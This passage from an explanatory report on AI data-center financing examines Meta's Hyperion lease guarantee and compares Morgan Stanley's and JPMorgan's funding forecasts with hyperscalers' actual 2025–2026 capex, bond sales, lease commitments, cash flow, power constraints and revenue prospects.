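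This guarantee helped set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). It also helped the bonds earn an A+ rating, one notch below Meta's own. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the financing, explains that a bond's rating follows the tenant's when the tenant backs the rent in this way.

### Who loses if Meta leaves

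If Meta left after the first four years, it would probably bear most of the loss, because the guarantee starts out slightly larger than the debt. If it left later, more of the loss could fall on others, starting with the venture's owners, mainly Blue Owl's funds, who would lose their equity first. Bondholders would lose money if the campus's value and Meta's payment together came to less than the remaining debt. Their protection therefore depends on Beignet repaying the debt at least as fast as the guarantee declines. After 16 years the guarantee ends, and repayment of any remaining debt would depend on the campus and whoever rents it.

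The guarantee also depends on Meta's ability to pay. A collapse in demand for AI computing could reduce the value of the campus, weaken Meta's finances and lead Meta to leave, all at the same time.

Meta puts its maximum loss from the venture at $46 billion, including rent, its own investment and the full guarantee. It has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. It also leaves the venture's debt off its balance sheet, saying it does not control the decisions that matter most to the venture's finances, such as finding new tenants or selling buildings.

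IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a formal flag for especially difficult judgments. S&P likewise assigned the guarantee zero value when assessing Meta, IFR reported, even though the guarantee made the bonds less risky.

Keeping the debt separate makes the bonds' interest about $430 million a year higher than it would be at the 5 percent rate that Patkar and colleagues gave for investment-grade bonds (own calculation). Meta's rent has to cover that extra interest for the project to break even.

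### Why JPMorgan's similar gap measures something else

JPMorgan expected public bonds to play a much larger part. Its November 2025 forecast, described in The Star's *Data-centre boom to dip into every debt market*, put spending at $5 trillion or more over five years. Hyperscalers themselves would provide the largest share. After counting bonds and other public borrowing, the bank's strategists estimated a remaining gap of $1.4 trillion, which private credit and governments could help fill.

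| Trillions of dollars | Morgan Stanley, July 2025 | JPMorgan, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Four years | Five years |
| Total spending | 2.9 | At least 5 |
| Hyperscalers' own cash | 1.4 | About 1.75 (own calculation) |
| Investment-grade bonds | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Leveraged finance (debt of riskier companies) | Not separate | 0.15 |
| Securitizations | 0.15 | Up to 0.2 |
| Remainder | 1.15 | 1.4 |

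JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion and Morgan Stanley's $1.5 trillion are not directly comparable, because the two banks subtracted different things. Morgan Stanley's gap is all the spending that hyperscalers' cash does not cover, including the part financed by bonds. The equivalent figure in JPMorgan's forecast is about $3.25 trillion. JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion is closer to the $1.15 trillion that remains in Morgan Stanley's forecast, which also includes private equity, venture capital and bank loans. On this basis, Morgan Stanley left 40 percent of all spending to private credit and other sources, and JPMorgan left 28 percent (own calculation).

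By June 2026, JPMorgan expected even more borrowing. Estrada reports that the bank forecast $5.5 trillion of spending, three-quarters of it ($4.1 trillion) financed by debt, including more than $2.1 trillion of high-grade corporate debt. Lenders were financing a larger share of each project, on average more than 85 percent of its cost. That month, for example, JPMorgan led a $4.25 billion bond sale that covered 95 percent of the cost of a Texas data center, which a highly rated tenant had leased for 15 years. Like Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan does business in the market it is forecasting.

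The revised forecast leaves as much as $2 trillion of debt outside the investment-grade market, which is hard to reconcile with JPMorgan's view that alternative channels would remain relatively small. The mismatch may arise because the $4.1 trillion counts some projects twice, once when a bank lends for construction and again when a bond repays the loan. In *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?*, Jackson and Liu (2026), of JPMorgan's asset management arm, expected many construction loans to move into the investment-grade market as data centers opened.

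The boundary between bonds and private credit is also unclear. Hyperion's bonds are rated investment grade, but Beignet sold them privately and they depend on a single project. Patkar and colleagues include private investment-grade debt in private credit, but another forecaster might count it as high-grade borrowing. If all $800 billion of private credit in Morgan Stanley's forecast were high-grade, adding the forecast's $200 billion of corporate bonds would bring high-grade debt to about 35 percent of total spending, close to the 38 percent in JPMorgan's June forecast (own calculation). This is an upper limit because some of that private credit would be riskier. Still, the banks may disagree more about whether hyperscalers will issue high-grade debt themselves than about how much of it the build-out needs.

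## How do spending and borrowing in 2025 and 2026 compare with the forecasts?

Data center spending was close to Morgan Stanley's forecast in 2025 and far above it in 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate from the research firm TrendForce that nine cloud companies' combined capex will be $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent from 2025. That is more than the $920 billion that Morgan Stanley forecast for the whole world in 2028. The nine companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent in China.

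Moody's counts six American companies, adding CoreWeave to TrendForce's five. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, gives its figures.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's July 2025 forecast, all data centers worldwide | 493 | 664 | 813 |
| TrendForce, nine cloud companies | 465 (own calculation) | 957 | Over 1,500 |
| Moody's, six American companies | – | 785 | Nearly 1,000 |

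If TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is right, the nine companies will have spent more than $2.9 trillion in three years (own calculation). Morgan Stanley expected worldwide spending to take four years to reach that amount.

### What the companies plan to spend

Vanguard puts hyperscaler capex in 2025 at $416 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totals the four largest companies' plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, although the two sources may treat leases differently.

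| Billions of dollars | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October | Spent July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |

The four companies spent about $515 billion in the first nine months, so they need to spend at least $205 billion in the last quarter to meet their plans. That is about what they spent in the third quarter, which was a record. Meta needs the largest increase in quarterly spending, from $35 billion to at least $49 billion. Alphabet must go from $51 billion to at least $63 billion.

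The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion combined. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that NVIDIA forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, about 90 percent more than a year earlier, which also suggests that spending will rise.

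### More capacity or higher prices?

Company capex and Morgan Stanley's forecast measure different things. Amazon's $220 billion of 2026 capex includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion spent in the third quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, about $77 billion of Amazon's 2026 capex will fall outside AWS (own calculation).

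The original forecast was too low, even after allowing for differences in timing. Morgan Stanley counts the whole cost of a site in the year it opens, but companies pay earlier. If they paid for everything a full year ahead, their 2026 spending should match the model's figure of $813 billion for 2027. TrendForce's total is still higher, even without Amazon's $77 billion, and it covers only nine companies. Assuming a full year also overstates how early companies pay for chips, which they usually install shortly before a site opens.

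Morgan Stanley's capacity estimates help show whether the world is building more capacity than the bank expected or paying more for it. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) gives the bank's latest estimates of 136 GW at the end of 2026 and 316 GW in 2030. At a steady growth rate, capacity would reach about 207 GW at the end of 2028, an increase of 71 GW in two years. The bank's 2025 model also implied about 71 GW of new capacity in those two years (own calculations).

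Over the same two years, Morgan Stanley's spending forecast has gone from $1.7 trillion for the whole world to $2.6 trillion for five companies. Capacity explains none of that increase if the gigawatt figures are comparable, but they may not be. The new estimates are for IT capacity, which normally excludes cooling and other overheads, while the 2025 model includes them. Multiplying the 71 GW by 1.3 to add the overheads gives about 93 GW, or 30 percent more than the 2025 model. The extra capacity would then explain about 60 percent of the extra spending, leaving 40 percent for higher prices, early payments for sites that open after 2028, and assets other than data centers (own calculation).

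Some of the price increase shows up in company results. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its third-quarter capex on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said this spending included higher memory and storage costs (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). The industry is therefore adding less computing capacity than the jump in capex suggests.

### Hyperscalers turned to bonds early

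Morgan Stanley's funding forecast was further off than its spending forecast. The bank assumed that hyperscalers would borrow $200 billion in the bond market from 2025 through 2028. Jackson and Liu count $109 billion of bonds from five hyperscalers in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $17 billion in all of 2024. The five companies therefore sold $303 billion of bonds in 18 months, about 50% more than the bank had expected over four years.

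Some of those bonds may have replaced old debt or paid for something else, so the two figures do not match exactly. The gap is still widening, though. Jackson and Liu expected $279 billion for all of 2026 and another $220 billion to $300 billion in 2027. They thought hyperscalers could approach 10 percent of the US investment-grade market by 2030.

Patkar and colleagues had expected bond sales to pick up once investors saw more revenue from AI. Instead, the companies seem to have sold bonds because their capex outgrew the cash available to pay for it. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). It also sold $12.4 billion of stock.

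Morgan Stanley's broader count of AI-related debt issued worldwide reached nearly $236 billion by May 31, 2026, about four times as much as in the same months of 2025, and the bank expected nearly $570 billion for the full year (Ajmera, 2026, *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026*). This count includes hyperscalers' bonds, so adding it to Jackson and Liu's figures would count the same bonds twice.

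### Did private credit lead?

Private credit is harder to measure because lenders do not have to publish their loans. In March 2026 Morgan Stanley's Lindsay Tyler still described it as the leading source of outside money in the bank's forecast, but said more cautiously that it had "served a role" since the forecast was made. Tyler also listed hyperscalers' bonds, bank construction loans, securitizations and high-yield bonds. High-yield bonds, which are issued by riskier borrowers, were a new way to pay for construction.

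The published totals give a rough upper limit on private lending. Morgan Stanley expected AI-related debt to more than double in 2026, so the 2025 total must have been below $285 billion and the two-year total at most $855 billion. Subtracting the $388 billion of hyperscaler bonds that Jackson and Liu counted or forecast leaves at most $467 billion for all other borrowing (own calculation). Even if all of that were private credit, private lenders would have supplied only about 1.2 times as much as the hyperscalers' bondholders, compared with four times in the original forecast.

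This limit holds only if Morgan Stanley's count includes most private loans, and it surely misses some. Private credit may well have lent about as much as the bank expected, since $800 billion over four years averages $200 billion a year. But it is unlikely to have led by close to the expected margin, because hyperscalers borrowed so much more themselves.

Private credit's share could grow later. Tyler said that hyperscalers put most of their cash into chips and split construction between their own capex and leases. Developers then have to borrow to build the leased sites, often from private lenders or banks. In March 2026 the largest hyperscalers had more than $600 billion of leases that had not started, most due to begin within two to five years.

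### Leases, purchase commitments and guarantees

According to Moody's figures in Lichtenberg, six companies' data center lease commitments now exceed $1.2 trillion, about one and a half times their capex for 2026. A lease commits a company to years of payments, much as a loan does, but the company does not record the full obligation as debt before the lease begins.

Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports the combined total from Alphabet's filing, $1.08 trillion. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four years of capex at Alphabet's 2026 rate. Not all of them will become capex, because they also cover energy and inventory, including AI chip systems that Alphabet sells to customers.

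Khanduja's team at Morgan Stanley Investment Management made the largest estimate, putting large data center operators' off-balance-sheet financing, leases and other future payments at about $3.4 trillion, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利Khanduja：预计2030年全球AI数据中心投资达5万亿美元* (2026). That figure probably includes most of the leases that Moody's counts and much of what Alphabet discloses. It also overlaps with the spending forecasts, because an order for chips to be delivered in 2028 is a commitment today and capex in 2028. Adding commitments to forecast capex would count those chips twice.

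Guarantees are the hardest form of debt exposure to see. At a roundtable on October 19, 2026, Mark Habib, who heads digital infrastructure at S&P Global Ratings, warned that hyperscalers may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows. According to EconoTimes, citing Reuters, Habib described hyperscalers that in effect guarantee a large development or support a smaller AI company. Some of these promises may not appear in company disclosures or in the deals S&P rates. Habib had no estimate of their size.

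Like Meta's guarantee in Louisiana, these promises are most likely to come due when the guarantor's own business is weak. Companies that report similar debt could therefore fare very differently in a downturn, and outsiders would have trouble telling beforehand which would do worse.

### Where the cash went

Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that hyperscalers would have a surplus of about $700 billion over four years after capex and payments to shareholders. Little of that surplus remains, and by Fitzgerald's count the four largest companies' free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the 12 months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following 12 months.

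Amazon (2026) reported that its operations generated $168 billion in cash over those 12 months, 29 percent more than the year before, but its free cash flow was negative $42 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, when capex was 121 percent of the cash from its operations. Paying a European Commission fine and building up inventory contributed to the shortfall. Meta's free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

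Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, reports that S&P expects free operating cash flow to be negative in both 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it follows, with no recovery until 2029. But Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Microsoft's Hood expects the company's free cash flow to stay positive in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027. The two forecasts cover different 12-month periods and may define cash flow differently, so both could be right.

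The tech companies' older businesses, whose profits pay for much of the data center build-out, are also growing more slowly. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11 percent in the third quarter, the slowest rate since the company began reporting it separately in 2022. Alphabet's advertising grew at its slowest rate in five quarters.

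### Investors ask for more

Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after its October 2026 results, and Meta's shares fell about 10 percent after its own. Bond investors had become more cautious months earlier. By August, according to Jackson and Liu, technology companies were paying a wider spread (the extra yield over government bonds) than the average investment-grade borrower, although they had long paid a narrower one. Orders for hyperscaler bonds in the United States were 3.5 to 4.5 times the amount on offer in the first half of the year, but only 1.4 times for the first surprise deal of the second half.

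Hyperscalers have responded by selling bonds abroad. In February 2026 Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year sterling bonds and received orders for nearly ten times that amount. Jackson and Liu consider selling abroad sensible, but see it as a sign that the dollar market alone cannot comfortably absorb the supply.

They do not expect a credit crisis. When asked about the autumn selloff in AI-related bonds, S&P's Habib also saw no major mismatch between prices and ratings that would require S&P to change its ratings. So far, the largest companies can still borrow, and their problem is the cost of borrowing.

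Investors demand much higher yields from weaker borrowers. The yield on a CoreWeave high-yield bond reached about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes, while bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus, which have Meta's support, yielded 6.58 percent at issue. On $10 billion of debt, that difference would cost about $840 million a year (own calculation). The gap also gives smaller companies a strong reason to seek a hyperscaler's guarantee, which would add to the obligations that worry Habib.

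### Construction delays

Supplier delays, as well as financing, are holding up construction. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, though its CFO, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

Power is the larger problem in the United States. Morgan Stanley expects about 5 GW of data center capacity to open in 2029 instead of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). That would push back $125 billion of spending by a year at the 2025 model's average US cost, or $300 billion at Huang's more recent figure of $60 billion per GW (own calculations).

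The bank also estimates that developers could be 32 GW short of power in 2028, about a third of what they need, and 72 GW short in 2029. The 32 GW is the gap left after counting possible supply from gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear plants. In 2025, Patkar and colleagues hoped these sources would close most of a 45 GW gap. A company that cannot get power may have to store chips it has already bought, and could then delay or cancel its next order.

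Local opposition adds to the delays. Morgan Stanley analysts cited by Lichtenberg found that resistance grows faster than a project's size, and the industry is planning ever larger campuses. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data center projects waiting for a grid connection. Pending requests in the state exceeded 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers. That is several times the world's current data center capacity, so developers will never build most of it.

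Morgan Stanley attributed the November 2026 fall in AI shares to fears after the US elections that construction would slow. It considered the fall excessive and argued that a longer build-out could support prices and extend the investment cycle. That is plausible for chip makers with more orders than they can fill, but a developer with a half-built site and a construction loan would have to pay interest for longer before collecting rent.

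### Can revenue repay the investment?

Morgan Stanley assumed in its 2025 forecast that generative AI would bring in more than $1 trillion of revenue a year by 2028. In March 2026, its software analyst Josh Baer estimated that generative AI could add $400 billion to the business software market by 2028. If the $400 billion is part of that total, at least $600 billion would have to come from consumers and other uses.

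Annual revenue of $1 trillion would be about enough to pay for the original plan. Each dollar invested in a data center costs roughly 20 cents a year, according to Epoch AI's figures, assuming that 60 percent of the money goes into computing equipment. The $2.9 trillion that TrendForce's nine companies are on course to spend by the end of 2027 would therefore cost about $570 billion a year (own calculation). That would leave $430 billion for electricity, staff, research and profit. AI revenue would not have to cover the whole cost, since some of the equipment serves ordinary cloud computing or improves advertising.

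Current sales are well short of that. AWS has annualized revenue of $184 billion, and Microsoft's Azure has about $133 billion, based on third-quarter revenue of $33.2 billion. Much of their combined $317 billion comes from computing unrelated to AI. Amazon expects AWS to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. If Azure grew at 40 percent too, their combined revenue would reach about $620 billion in the autumn of 2028 (own calculation). Other clouds, chatbot subscriptions and AI software would have to supply the rest and also make up for the part of the $620 billion that would not come from AI.

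Adding up AI companies' revenue can also count the same money twice. The AI developer Anthropic has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, according to Herrera. When a business pays Anthropic to use its models and Anthropic pays Microsoft to run them, both companies record revenue. Only the business's payment brings new money into the industry, and it has to cover what Anthropic pays Microsoft.

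There is nevertheless good evidence of strong demand. Azure grew 48 percent in the third quarter and AWS grew 39 percent, its fastest rate in nearly five years. AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. But these profits do not yet reflect most of the recent spending, because companies spread the cost of a server over its useful life, which Alphabet puts at six years. AWS's capex in the same quarter was almost three times its operating profit, and most of that cost will reduce profits in later years.

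Meta has seen less return on its spending so far because it does not rent out computing on the scale of the other three. It says its Muse models are very expensive to run and expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Even then, it says, the models will need more revenue to become profitable.

S&P's models generally assume that revenue growth will speed up in 2028. Habib said the main risk to hyperscalers' ratings is that profits will fall short of expectations. If revenue arrived two years late, the companies would still be borrowing heavily in 2029, when S&P expects their cash flow to recover, and the servers they bought in 2025 would be nearing replacement.
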